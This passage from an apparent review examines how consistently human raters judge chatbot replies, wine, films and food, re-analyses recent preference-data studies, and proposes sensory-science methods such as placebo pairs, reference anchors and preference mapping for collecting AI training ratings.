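A much longer series of repeat tests is becoming available for people's own preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) describes a dataset in which 160 people rated the same 52 items in seven surveys. The items are not AI outputs, but 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, which makes them a good match for the paid raters developers employ.

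### Inconsistent people or divided people

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) examined repeated moral choices outside AI. Its 82 participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered sixty such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout to make them harder to recognize.

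On three of the six questions, almost everyone chose the same patient, and the average participant gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. Participants disagreed with each other on the other three, where the average was 86% to 88%. This measure gives higher scores than the one behind the 68% in the chatbot retest, because a person's usual answer by definition makes up at least half of their answers. Someone guessing at random twenty times would score about 59%. Given how much participants varied, an average of 86% to 88% means that two answers from the same person agreed roughly 80% of the time.

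On the most divisive question, 53% of choices went to one patient and 47% to the other. Two random people would agree on it about half the time, but each person's own repeated answers agreed about 80% of the time. So most of the disagreement came from stable differences between people, and a smaller part from people changing their minds. Participants also took longer on the divisive questions and were less consistent on decisions they found hard.

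This separation isn't possible with the chatbot retests, because no two participants in the memory study judged the same pair. Applying the 80% figure to chatbot replies would be risky, because each kidney patient was described by five listed features, and a participant who saw a question up to twenty times may have settled on an answer or remembered it.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

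In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeats in existing data. They argue that developers should find out whether ratings reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They borrow two ideas from social science for this.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that in 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found only weak correlations between people's answers to some political questions at different times, which suggested that many respondents had no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues also use the psychologist Paul Slovic's idea of a constructed preference, a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. It partly reflects what the person cares about, but it can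 change with the wording of the question. For example, people may react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then compared the lists to find near-duplicates rated by the same person. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. Two ratings counted as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more.

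| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median inconsistency rate per rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |

The researchers conclude from the medians that inconsistency is routine for the typical rater and does not come from a few unreliable ones. However, the PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. Only a fifth of all pairs are inconsistent, yet the typical rater is inconsistent on more than half of their pairs. Both can be true only if a few other raters contributed a great many consistent pairs. This is unlikely given a figure from earlier drafts, quoted in an appendix, that 26.55% of PRISM raters had at least one inconsistency. If the other 73% had none, the median would be zero.

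The same appendix analyzes a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The median of 56.4% very probably comes from that pool, and the average difference of 23.7 probably does too. If the 136 inconsistent pairs differed by about 35 points, as the subset the researchers examined closely did, the average over all 683 pairs could not exceed 19.

The larger pool appears to contain pairs of ratings for the same prompt, even when the replies differ. PRISM participants scored up to four models' replies to each opening prompt, giving up to six pairs per prompt, or about 48,000 over the dataset's 8,011 conversations. If so, a rater who gave a good reply 80 and a bad one 40 would count as inconsistent, even though ratings are meant to separate good replies from bad ones. The 56.4% is therefore not a usable estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

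The 19.9% is closer to a retest rate, but it still includes pairs with different replies. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 65 had the same reply, and 44 of those also came from the same model. Calculating a true retest rate would also require the number of identical pairs that raters scored consistently. There were at most 683 identical pairs, so the rate is at least 6.4% (44 of 683) and could be much higher.

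The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these pairs the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. For instance, one prompt asks how a named school records and shares grades (average score 28), while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps (average score 51). Across the four pairs, raters scored the prompt the researchers judged more harmful over 15 points higher in 106 cases. All of these are among the 240 cases classed as inconsistent under the 15-point rule, so at least 44% of the supposed inconsistencies were sensible distinctions.

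The three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are better evidence. In those pairs, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. On average, raters scored the first wording 15 points higher than the second. Random error would not produce that gap, so the wording itself seems to have influenced them, although some may have seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" in one version and maximizing power output in the other.

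### The 44 classified cases

Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and 4 as measurement artifacts, such as a rater apparently not reading the reply. They judged the remaining case to be a real opinion that had not yet settled. In one of the non-attitudes, a rater scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In one of the constructed preferences, a rater scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.

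These shares do not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The researchers acknowledge that they selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so 57% of them may be a tiny fraction of all ratings. A case also arises only when a person sends the same prompt and gets the same reply more than once, so greetings and thanks, which made up 18 of the 44, are far more common here than in ordinary data.

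The labels also depend heavily on the coder's opinion of what people can have a preference about. All 18 generic exchanges were labelled non-attitudes, and Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful. But one criterion for the classification was whether a stable preference was plausible for that kind of content, so the pattern is partly a result of how the categories were defined.

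The greeting's differing scores have another possible explanation. PRISM participants often rated several replies side by side, on a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" with the numbers hidden. Someone might put a greeting at the top when the other replies were strange and in the middle when all the replies were similar. The score would change even though the person's ranking of the replies had not. Testing this would require looking at the other replies on the screen each time.

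### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the more inconsistent PluriHarms raters reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. If so, inconsistency would change the conclusions developers draw from the data, as well as adding random error.

This filter compares a rater's scores for different prompts, rather than repeated judgements of the same prompt. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much a rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random selections of that rater's scores. A rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a 95 looks consistent, while one who gives a question about prevention a 10 and a request for methods a 95 looks inconsistent but may just be reading more closely.

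Raters who looked consistent also gave higher harm scores (the correlation between inconsistency and harm was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this to mean that inconsistent raters are biased toward leniency. The same correlation would also arise if some people react to the topic as a whole, and so give uniformly high scores, while others judge each request on its details.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority. Drawing only from the consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be 11%, and the published 18.6% is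 close to the combined total of 28 changes. Dropping half of the raters at random would also change some verdicts on closely divided prompts, so filtering by consistency would have to change more verdicts than that to show an effect.

### Objections to the idea of missing preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections, including that better statistics can account for the inconsistency, for example by giving each rater a reliability score. They reply that a person with no opinion and a person who is sensitive to wording need different remedies, because a developer should discard the first person's answers but find a better way to ask the second. This is right in principle, but as the researchers say, developers cannot tell the two apart by repeating a question, because both will give varying answers. Developers would also have to vary the wording.

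Errors average out over many ratings if they are random, but not if a feature such as wording pushes most people in the same direction. This happened with the reactor prompts, but they are only one example.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone would not explain raters' inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the content. Still, someone can pass an occasional check without reading every reply, and the seven-second rater in *PriorProof* shows that haste can fully explain one person's inconsistency. In the PluriHarms data, age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the differences in inconsistency between raters, so developers could not use them to screen for inconsistent raters in advance.

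Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 annotations would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, each separated from the original by 20 or more other items. Planned repeats would give far better evidence than accidental repeats found in old datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how common non-attitudes are in developers' training data, or whether filtering them out would improve a reward model.

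### Failing to notice a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested raters with a different method, called choice blindness. In the 2005 experiment that introduced it, psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly handed them the other photograph, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

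Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of chatbot responses from an Anthropic dataset. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected response and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, that page instead showed the rejected response under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

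One participant, for example, had preferred an answer that explained how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. The page then displayed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate" because it ranked Lucifer just below the sun and moon in brightness.

The experiment did not measure how often participants would make the same choice again, because they never judged the same pair twice. Wu takes the result as evidence against the assumption that raters' preferences reflect stable internal states, but a rater can have a stable preference and still miss a swap. For example, a rater might prefer the more detailed answer every time, forget which of two similar texts contained which details, and then defend whichever one the page displays. Conversely, someone who chose by tossing a coin could notice the swap by remembering the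 text.

Their explanations suggest that many did remember something about their original choice. In 69 of the 200 trials, the reasons fitted that choice even though the page displayed the other response. In 42 they fitted the swapped response, and in 71 they were too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it". So participants clearly defended a choice they had not made in only 21% of trials, although nobody objected in 91%. Language models did most of this classification, and the researcher checked it manually. Some participants may also have noticed but said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

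The experiment does not show that ordinary preference data contains wrong labels, because the website recorded the original choice before the swap, and real annotation projects do not swap responses. Wu separately used flipped labels to test how reward models would cope if labels were wrong, whatever the reason.

The finding matters more for projects that ask raters to explain or confirm their earlier choices. A plausible explanation is weak evidence that the rater had that reason at the time. The finding is also a reason for caution about the 92% of PRISM participants who endorsed their 2023 statements, since people seem quite willing to accept an opinion when told it is theirs. A swap may even change later preferences. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people's next choices between the faces followed the manipulated choice. Showing Wu's participants the swapped and unswapped pairs again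 a few days later would test whether this happens with text, and Wu lists such retesting as future work.

### Wine judges and film ratings

Experts can be inconsistent too, as a series of wine tests shows. Robert Hodgson, a winemaker and retired professor, persuaded the California State Fair's wine competition to test its judges. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008) reports the results from 2005 to 2008, with 65 to 70 judges a year. Each panel of four judges tasted flights of about 30 wines. The judges did not know that a flight included three glasses poured from the same bottle.

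About one judge in ten kept all their scores for the same wine within a single medal category. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine both a bronze and a gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. The physicist Leonard Mlodinow reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2009 that the most consistent judges in one year were about average in other years. Their consistency may therefore have been partly luck, which makes one short test a weak basis for choosing permanent raters.

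Wine judging is an unusually hard test of consistency because the judges could not recognize the repeated wine, they tasted many similar wines in a row, and their palates tired. Raters can reread chatbot replies, though long replies can also tire them. Sensory laboratories also test people with placebo pairs, which are two identical samples presented as if they might differ.

People re-rating films, by contrast, can be helped by remembering both the film and what they thought of it. *Recommending and Evaluating Choices in a Virtual Community of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) reports an early test of an online film recommender in which some users rated the same films again after six weeks. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.83.

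In *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009), 118 people rated 100 films on a five-star scale three times, with at least a day between the first two sessions and at least fifteen days before the third. The typical difference between sessions (the root mean square) was between 0.56 and 0.82 stars, depending on which ratings the analysis included. People repeated very high and very low ratings more reliably than those in the middle.

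These differences include the errors of two ratings. If the errors are independent and equally large, each rating has a typical error of about 0.4 to 0.6 stars, and even a perfect predictor would miss by that much on average. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, ended in the same year, and its winning entry had an error of about 0.86 stars. The comparison is rough because the people and films differed, but it suggests that a considerable part of the apparent failure to predict taste was viewers' own inconsistency.

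### What makes people more consistent

Larger differences between items seem to increase self-agreement most. The kidney study has the clearest evidence, with self-agreement near 100% on the easy questions and around 80% on the divisive ones. The wine and film results and the strong preferences in the chatbot retest fit the same pattern. Developers could make their data look more reliable by discarding close pairs, as the memory study did. But their reward model would then get no training on close choices, which are common once most of a language model's responses are acceptable. Collecting several judgements of each close pair would keep that information but cost more.

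Clearer criteria probably help too. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) had two professionals assess spoken descriptions of films for blind audiences, two thirds of them written by AI, and repeated some items. They measured self-agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect consistency. Kappa was between 0.56 and 0.72 for errors of grammar or fluency, but 0.04, barely better than chance, for a "contextual gap", meaning that a description did not follow well from what came before. Yet the overall star ratings reached 0.72 and 0.80, higher than most of the specific errors. A professional's overall impression can evidently be consistent without a detailed rubric, at least when the items differ greatly in quality, as the human and AI descriptions did.

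A precise criterion can also make raters consistent about the wrong thing. Raters can count grammatical errors more consistently than they can judge whether a reply was comforting, but a user in distress may care only about comfort. Ghafouri and colleagues add that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will give the same ratings on a repeat test, even if the developer meant something else.

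The case for comparing replies instead of scoring them is based mostly on reasoning. Suppose a rater gives two replies 80 and 60 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Thursday after becoming stricter. Both scores have changed by more than the 15 points that Ghafouri and colleagues allow, but the rater would choose the same reply on both days. Comparison removes the effect of this drift. It doesn't help when a rater weighs accuracy on one day and tone on the next, and when two replies are nearly equal, a trivial change of opinion can reverse the choice.

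The experiments also don't clearly favor comparison over rating. The repeated choices in *PriorProof* were more consistent than the repeated ratings in Qiu and colleagues' study, but the tasks and people differed too much to tell whether the method was the reason. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, ratings showed a small advantage for one model over another that rankings of whole conversations did not. Their participants ranked and rated each set of conversations only once. Having the same people do both again a few days later would show directly which method they repeat more reliably.

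## What sensory laboratories learned about measuring preference

Makers of food, drink and audio equipment have dealt with inconsistent raters and divided tastes for much longer than AI developers have. Their field, sensory evaluation, has standard procedures for both problems. Some would work for generated text, images or sound with little change, but others depend on features of food that text does not share.

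### Separate panels for separate questions

A year after the Bradley-Terry paper, Bradley (1953) divided taste panels into four types in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*. A panel for detecting differences has three to ten skilled judges, who might test whether new packaging changes a flavor. A quality-control panel, also small and experienced, checks that a product stays the same from day to day. Official graders score products against a uniform standard. Only a consumer panel measures preference. It has many untrained members, who should represent the people who buy the product. Bradley advised giving these panelists few items and a simple task.

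Laboratories often chose skilled judges with the triangle test, in which a taster tries three samples, two of them identical, and picks the odd one out. Someone who tastes no difference will guess right a third of the time. Bradley showed how to stop testing a candidate once the evidence is clear. In one example, a good candidate is right at least 65% of the time and a poor one at most 40%. After m tests, the laboratory accepts anyone with more than 0.53m + 2.87 right answers and rejects anyone with fewer than 0.53m − 2.87. A candidate who is always right passes after seven tests, while one who is right exactly 65% or 40% of the time needs about 21 on average. Screening matters because a panel that finds no difference may consist of poor tasters.

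Triangle tests would suit generated sound. One proposed use is to check whether anyone hears the change when a developer makes a speech generator cheaper to run. Listeners would hear the same sentence three times, twice from the original and once from the cheaper version, and try to pick the odd one out. Text is harder to test this way because a reader can find the odd one out by comparing the words. Another proposal is to show readers three different answers to one prompt, two from one model and one from another, but this would test whether they recognize a model's style.

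Sensory laboratories separate describing a product from rating how much people like it. Ares and Varela, in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, explain that for description, laboratories select assessors with keen senses, teach them a shared vocabulary and give them clear references for each scale. Untrained consumers then rate how much they like the product, commonly on a nine-point hedonic scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely". Trained assessors should not rate liking, because their training teaches them to set their own preferences aside and judge one attribute at a time. A panel of about ten is also too small to represent a market.

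Consumers may be able to describe products. They differ widely in what they mean by a word such as "creamy", but Ares and Varela cite several studies in which consumers' average ratings distinguished products much as a trained panel's did. Training seems to help people mainly with the products they trained on. If the same holds for text, a rater who has practiced on summaries may be no better than anyone else at judging poems.

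### When experts stand in for consumers

When experts' scores replace consumers' liking, they can favor the products that consumers like less. Two sensory scientists at the University of California, Davis, had 110 consumers rate 22 olive oils labelled extra virgin. Olive Oil Times reported that the consumers seemed to prefer rancid oils to the bitter, pungent ones that expert tasters favor. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analyzed more than 6,000 blind wine tastings. On average, tasters liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones, but those with wine training did not show this tendency.

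However, experts' preferences are sometimes a good guide to those of ordinary users. *The Perception and Measurement of Headphone Sound Quality* (Olive, 2022) describes tests in which trained and untrained listeners in four countries rated the same four headphones. Both groups had much the same preferences, and the trained listeners were more consistent. So a developer who wants to use expert raters should first compare their ratings with those of ordinary users on the same sample of outputs.

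AI developers often ask the same person to identify specific errors and to say how good the result is overall. In Rios and colleagues' study, for example, two professionals marked specific errors in audio descriptions of films and also gave overall star ratings. A sensory laboratory would have the professionals mark only the errors and would ask blind people how much they liked the descriptions. It would also avoid asking everyone for both kinds of judgement at once. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2012, no longer the current edition) advises against adding further questions to a preference test because people's first choice may bias their later answers.

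### Preferences between identical samples

A preference question normally has no right answer, but researchers can create one by serving the same product twice. People who still report a preference may be reacting to the order of the samples, or may feel that they have to choose.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave such placebo pairs to more than 2,000 people. With potato chips, only about 30% of tasters chose "no preference", wherever it stood on the answer sheet. When the sheet offered two or three versions of this option, the share rose to as much as 60%. Random ticking would give very similar results, 33% with one "no preference" box among three and 60% with three among five. This suggests that the options on the form influenced people more than the chips did, though it doesn't prove that they ticked at random.

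The rate at which people state a preference between identical samples also varies between countries. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, had 96 Americans and 192 Japanese compare grapefruit juices. When the two juices were identical, 76% of the Americans and 91% of the Japanese stated a preference rather than reporting none.

Rating scales reduce the problem only slightly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) tested chips, orange juice and cookies in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, and a majority of consumers reported false preferences. Somewhat fewer did so when they rated their liking of each sample instead of choosing between the two. A six-point scale produced the fewest false preferences, but only because having fewer categories makes equal scores more likely.

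Some individual choices may reflect real differences between the chips, since no two potato chips are exactly alike and the researchers call the samples "putatively" identical. That explanation is less plausible for juice. Preferences between different products may still be real, but the results mean that researchers need a baseline before they can interpret the answers.

### Using the placebo rate as a baseline

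Suppose that 200 people compare two identical samples and 200 others compare products A and B.

| | First sample, or A | No preference | Second sample, or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo pair | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Real pair | 90 | 30 | 80 |

The split between A and B, 90 to 80, is well within chance, but the share with no preference has halved, from 30% to 15%. Comparing the two rows gives a chi-square of 13.2 with 2 degrees of freedom, and a value that large would occur by chance about one time in 700. People probably notice a difference between A and B but disagree about which is better. A researcher who looked only at the 90 to 80 split would conclude that they are indifferent.

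*Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) discusses this use of the placebo rate, which sensory researchers call an identicality norm. The norm can indicate divided tastes even when each person judges only once. A single forced choice per person cannot do this, as the two-trial calculation showed. However, the norm does not show whether a particular person would choose A again.

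The norm has to be accurate. Treating the placebo shares of 35%, 30% and 35% as exact would raise the chi-square to 22.1. If they came from only 60 people, allowing for that uncertainty would lower it to 7.0, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Christensen and colleagues found that an earlier test gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample, and they identified two better tests. A norm borrowed from another population can also mislead. Americans who had no preference between A and B 15% of the time would look more indifferent than people tasting identical juice if the norm were the Japanese rate of 9%.

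Some researchers have instead used the placebo pair to remove tasters who state a false preference. In an example from Quirk's, people who respond to the products prefer one brand by 60% to 40%, but including respondents who are swayed by order or who state a preference between identical samples shrinks the gap from 20 points to 14. The gap would shrink by this much if those respondents made up 30% of the sample and split evenly between the brands.

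Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) warn in *Paired Preference Tests* that screening out people who state a preference between identical products greatly reduces the sample. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* puts the remainder at roughly 20–35% of the original. The protocol in that study used unusual instructions and questions to discourage false preferences, and kept 80–90%. Screening may also remove people with real preferences, since someone who politely names a favorite between identical chips can still prefer salty ones.

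Using placebo pairs for chatbots is still a proposal here, since these experiments tested only food. Readers would notice two copies of the same text, but a developer could have one model answer each prompt twice and randomly label the answers "system A" and "system B". A reader might reasonably prefer one answer to the other, but over many prompts neither label would have better answers on average. The share of ties would then be the baseline for comparing two different systems. In the chatbot memory study, 18% of judgements were ties. It's hard to tell whether that is high or low without knowing how often the same people would call two answers from a single system "about the same".

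### Order and presentation

Suppose A and B are equally good, but 60% of people choose whichever they try first. If everyone starts with A, A wins 60 to 40, but if half start with B, the result is even. ASTM therefore has researchers serve the two orders equally often. Staff label each sample with a random three-digit code and prepare both out of sight, in the same vessels and quantities. They should also avoid small temperature differences that could tell people which sample is which. The standard calls for 158 people in a one-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting a 60:40 preference and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

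Order does not always have an effect. Hasegawa and colleagues found no clear bias toward the first sample or the higher code number, but they still recommend balancing because other experiments have found such effects.

Balancing is easy to apply to AI outputs. Qiu and colleagues did so by repeating pairs of chatbot responses in reverse order. Developers could also hide incidental differences, such as how quickly each answer appears on the screen. But balancing removes position bias only from the average. If each pair gets one judgement, as often happens in preference datasets, some labels will still reflect position, and a reward model will learn from them as if they reflected quality.

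### Repeated pairs

Repeating a pair can help researchers find which product people prefer, as well as measure consistency. Moody, a market researcher, gives an example in which 250 people compare two oatmeals twice. In the first round 55% prefer A, which is not a significant difference at the 90% confidence level. Excluding the 80 people who switch in the second round, the split is 97 to 73, which is significant. In a database of 119 real tests, this method found 13 significant differences that simpler procedures would have missed.

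The remaining 170 people still include some lucky guessers, so their 57% preference for A is not an estimate of what the whole public prefers. Moody also warns that some people may deliberately choose the other product the second time to be fair to both.

In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues built repeats into a single tasting. Their tetradic test uses four samples, two of each product, so a taster with a firm preference should favor both samples of the same product. Someone who picked two of the four at random would pick one of each product two times in three. With two separate pairs, random choices would be inconsistent only half the time, so presenting four samples together makes guessing easier to detect.

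Ninety consumers compared classic with lightly salted chips, and a fruit drink containing 8% sugar with one containing 7%. Each person took the tetradic test, an ordinary placebo test and a triadic test, which uses three samples with two the same. Fewer than 30% chose "no preference" in any of the tests. As a group, the consumers favored the saltier chips and the sweeter drink in every test. But even people who were consistent within the triadic or tetradic test were inconsistent from one test to another.

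Lam and colleagues conclude that researchers should combine many people's results when products differ only slightly. The same probably applies to chatbots that adapt to each user. If two answers are as similar as those fruit drinks, a few choices from one person will mostly be noise, though the average of many people's choices may be reliable.

The tetradic design also avoids the odd-sample bias that *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests* (Yoon, Kim and Lee, 2020) reports in tests where two of the three samples are the same. A tetradic test uses two of each sample, so there is no odd one. Researchers have already repeated pairs of AI outputs, as in the chatbot retests, but a tetradic test of chatbots would need four different answers, two from each system, because readers would recognize exact copies.

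### Fixed reference samples

Scores on a rating scale depend on what else the rater has just judged. Bradley quotes Harrison and Elder, who called a taste scale a "rubber yardstick" unless tasters also get more than one fixed standard. They had repeatedly seen a wide gap between two samples' scores shrink when they added a better third sample.

Headphone researchers include reference standards in their listening tests. In *A Statistical Model that Predicts Listeners' Preference Ratings*, a study of around-ear and on-ear headphones, listeners rated seven headphones in each trial, including a high anchor that the researchers expected people to like and low anchors that they expected people to dislike. A similar study of in-ear headphones used a hidden reference and a low anchor.

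Anchors make it possible to correct for different uses of a scale:

adjusted score = (score − low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose one rater gives the anchors 40 and 90 and a new response 70, while a stricter rater gives them 20 and 70 and the response 50. If each rater's scores are adjusted so that the low anchor is 0 and the high anchor is 1, both give the response 0.6. Anchors might also have helped explain why one PRISM participant gave the same greeting such different scores.

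The correction fails for raters who dislike the high anchor. If someone gives the low anchor 60 and the high anchor 50, a response they score at 70 gets a corrected score of −1, although they liked it more than either anchor. AI developers have tried part of this practice. For example, the reward model for Step 3.5 Flash compares each response with a fixed reference, although the judge is a model and not a person.

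### Mapping tastes and looking for groups

Preference mapping combines data from the two separate panels. A trained panel scores each product on attributes such as sweetness, and consumers rate how much they like the same products. NIZO, a food research company, gives typical sizes of 10 to 12 experts and 80 to 100 consumers. Researchers usually condense the attributes into a few dimensions, then fit a curve for each consumer that predicts liking from a product's position on those dimensions. Consumers with similar curves may form a group.

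Take three drinks with sweetness levels of 2, 5 and 8. Sixty people like a sweetness of 2 best, and 40 like 8 best. Each person's liking on the nine-point scale is

liking = 9 − (sweetness − personal ideal)² / 6

| Sweetness | Liking among the 60 | Liking among the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |

The middle drink has the highest average, but it is nobody's favorite. A curve fitted to the averages peaks at a sweetness of 4.4, which is nobody's favorite either. A company might reasonably choose the middle drink if it can sell only one, but with two it could offer everyone a drink they rate 9.

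The middle drink has the highest average rating because people in this example tolerate a moderate departure from their ideal. If everybody gave it a 5, the least sweet drink would have the highest average, even though nobody's ranking of the three had changed. Paired comparisons would not show this change, so hedonic ratings are useful here despite their faults.

Individual curves can also help show whether the groups are real clusters. In the example, a plot of all 100 ideals has one peak at 2, another at 8 and a gap between them that would not appear if the ideals were spread evenly from 1 to 9.

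Researchers could apply this method to chatbots by having trained raters score responses for length, directness or number of caveats, and having users rate how much they like the same responses. To fit a curve like those above, each person must rate responses at three or more levels of an attribute, and at more if people are inconsistent. The benchmark by Frick and colleagues has too few votes per person for this. The full procedure is still a proposal for chatbots, although researchers have fitted related models to individual users' choices.

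Untrained people can also help to draw the map. Orden, Fernández-Fernández and colleagues (2020), in *Geometric and statistical techniques for projective mapping of chocolate chip cookies*, gave 349 young consumers nine cookies and a large sheet of paper, and asked them to place similar cookies close together. Two of the samples were secretly the same brand, and these ended up close together on the combined map. The map became highly stable with about 200 people, but its two main dimensions explained only 41% of the variation in where people put the cookies. Readers could arrange chatbot responses in the same way, though the disagreement over meaning in Qiu and colleagues' study suggests that their maps would differ quite a lot from one another.

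### A preference model for headphones

Sean Olive and colleagues at the audio company Harman built something close to a reward model for headphones. Listening tests are slow and expensive, so they used physical measurements to predict listeners' ratings.

The researchers first needed ratings that did not depend on brand or comfort. Olive describes using a single headphone to simulate every model by reproducing its loudness at each frequency. Ratings of these "virtual" headphones correlated with ratings of the actual ones at 0.86 to 0.99. About 130 listeners then rated 31 models. On average, they preferred sound close to the Harman target, a curve that approximates the sound of a good loudspeaker in a normal room.

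To predict a rating, the researchers place a headphone on an artificial ear, measure its response and subtract the target curve. They calculate how much the difference varies and how steeply it tilts toward the bass or treble. According to Olive, a formula based on these two numbers had a correlation of 0.86 with listeners' ratings and an error of 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. A similar formula for in-ear headphones had a correlation of 0.91. The researchers then predicted ratings for 158 headphones without running a listening test on each. These high correlations are for average ratings, which are easier to predict than one person's choice.

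Olive, Welti and Khonsaripour also looked for groups among the listeners. Their method starts with each listener separately and repeatedly merges those with the most similar ratings. Olive reports three classes, which differ mainly in how much bass they prefer:

| Class | Share of listeners | Men | Women | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the target | 64% | 69% | 56% | 70% | 65% |
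| 4–6 decibels more bass | 15% | 18% | 4% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 decibels less bass | 21% | 13% | 40% | 0% | 25% |

The table's figures must be approximate, because the largest class's overall share is lower than its share among either trained or untrained listeners. The two groups had similar preferences on average, but the class that wanted less bass included a quarter of untrained listeners, 40% of women and no trained listeners, so a company that relied on trained listeners would have missed it.

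The classes may also be slices of a continuum, since they differ mainly along one dimension and the merging method would divide even a smooth range of tastes into classes. Olive's remedy of giving people a bass control works either way. A similar control for the length or detail of a chatbot's answers would let users express a preference without comparing answers. Listeners in another Harman experiment set bass and treble this way, and their settings varied with the music, their age and their experience.

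The formula uses the absolute size of the tilt, so it penalizes extra bass even for the 15% who like it. The virtual headphone also does not reproduce some kinds of distortion, which Olive considers usually inaudible, so a manufacturer could get a high predicted score for a badly distorting headphone by giving it the right curve. Olive acknowledges that the tests included too few headphones, too few kinds of music and too few women, and that hearing loss may explain some of the differences.

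### Burgers designed by AI

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*, Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026) tested AI-generated recipes in a blind tasting at a San Francisco restaurant. They trained a model on 2,216 burger recipes from Food.com. The model learned which of 146 ingredients tend to occur together and in what amounts, then generated a million new recipes.

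The researchers had no ratings to train on, so they used popularity as a proxy for taste. To choose a "delicious" burger, they removed recipes too similar to existing ones and took the one the model generated most often. For other burgers, they first looked for a low environmental impact or a high nutrition score. The model supplied only ingredients and quantities, so an executive chef worked out how to cook the five chosen recipes.

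Each of 101 diners rated the five burgers and a Big Mac on a seven-point scale.

| Burger | Main ingredient | Overall liking | Flavor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Mac | Beef | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Delicious 1 | Meat | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Delicious 2 | Meat | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Sustainable 1 | Mushroom | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Sustainable 2 | Beef and mushroom | Not significantly different from the Big Mac | Not significantly different from the Big Mac |
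| Nutritious | Beans | 3.8 | 4.0 |

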